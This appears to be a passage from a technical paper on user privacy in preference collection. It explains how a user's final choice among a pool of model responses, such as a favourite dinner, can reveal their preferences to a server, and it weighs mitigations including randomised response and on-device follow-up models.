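In a small pool, revealing the final choice can undo the protection completely. In the UserAlign example with four dinners, three comparisons narrowed the direction of the person's preference vector to between −27° and 90°, the range in which the curry is the best of the four dishes. A server that sees the person continue from the curry, and assumes it is their favourite, can infer the same range without seeing any comparisons. With 50 responses, the final choice carries up to 5.6 bits of information and suggests that the user prefers one response to the 49 others. Randomised response has the same weakness, since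 a true final choice makes the earlier false reports much less useful as protection.

The device could hide the choice by continuing from five responses at once and showing the user only the continuation of the one they chose. That uses five times as many tokens, and the follow-up question may identify the response anyway, as "Can I use less coconut milk?" fits the curry but not the roast. Starting a new conversation with a self-contained question avoids sending the chosen text, but still reveals its subject. The only complete solution is to answer the follow-up with a model on the user's own device, which would probably give worse answers than the large model that generated the pool.
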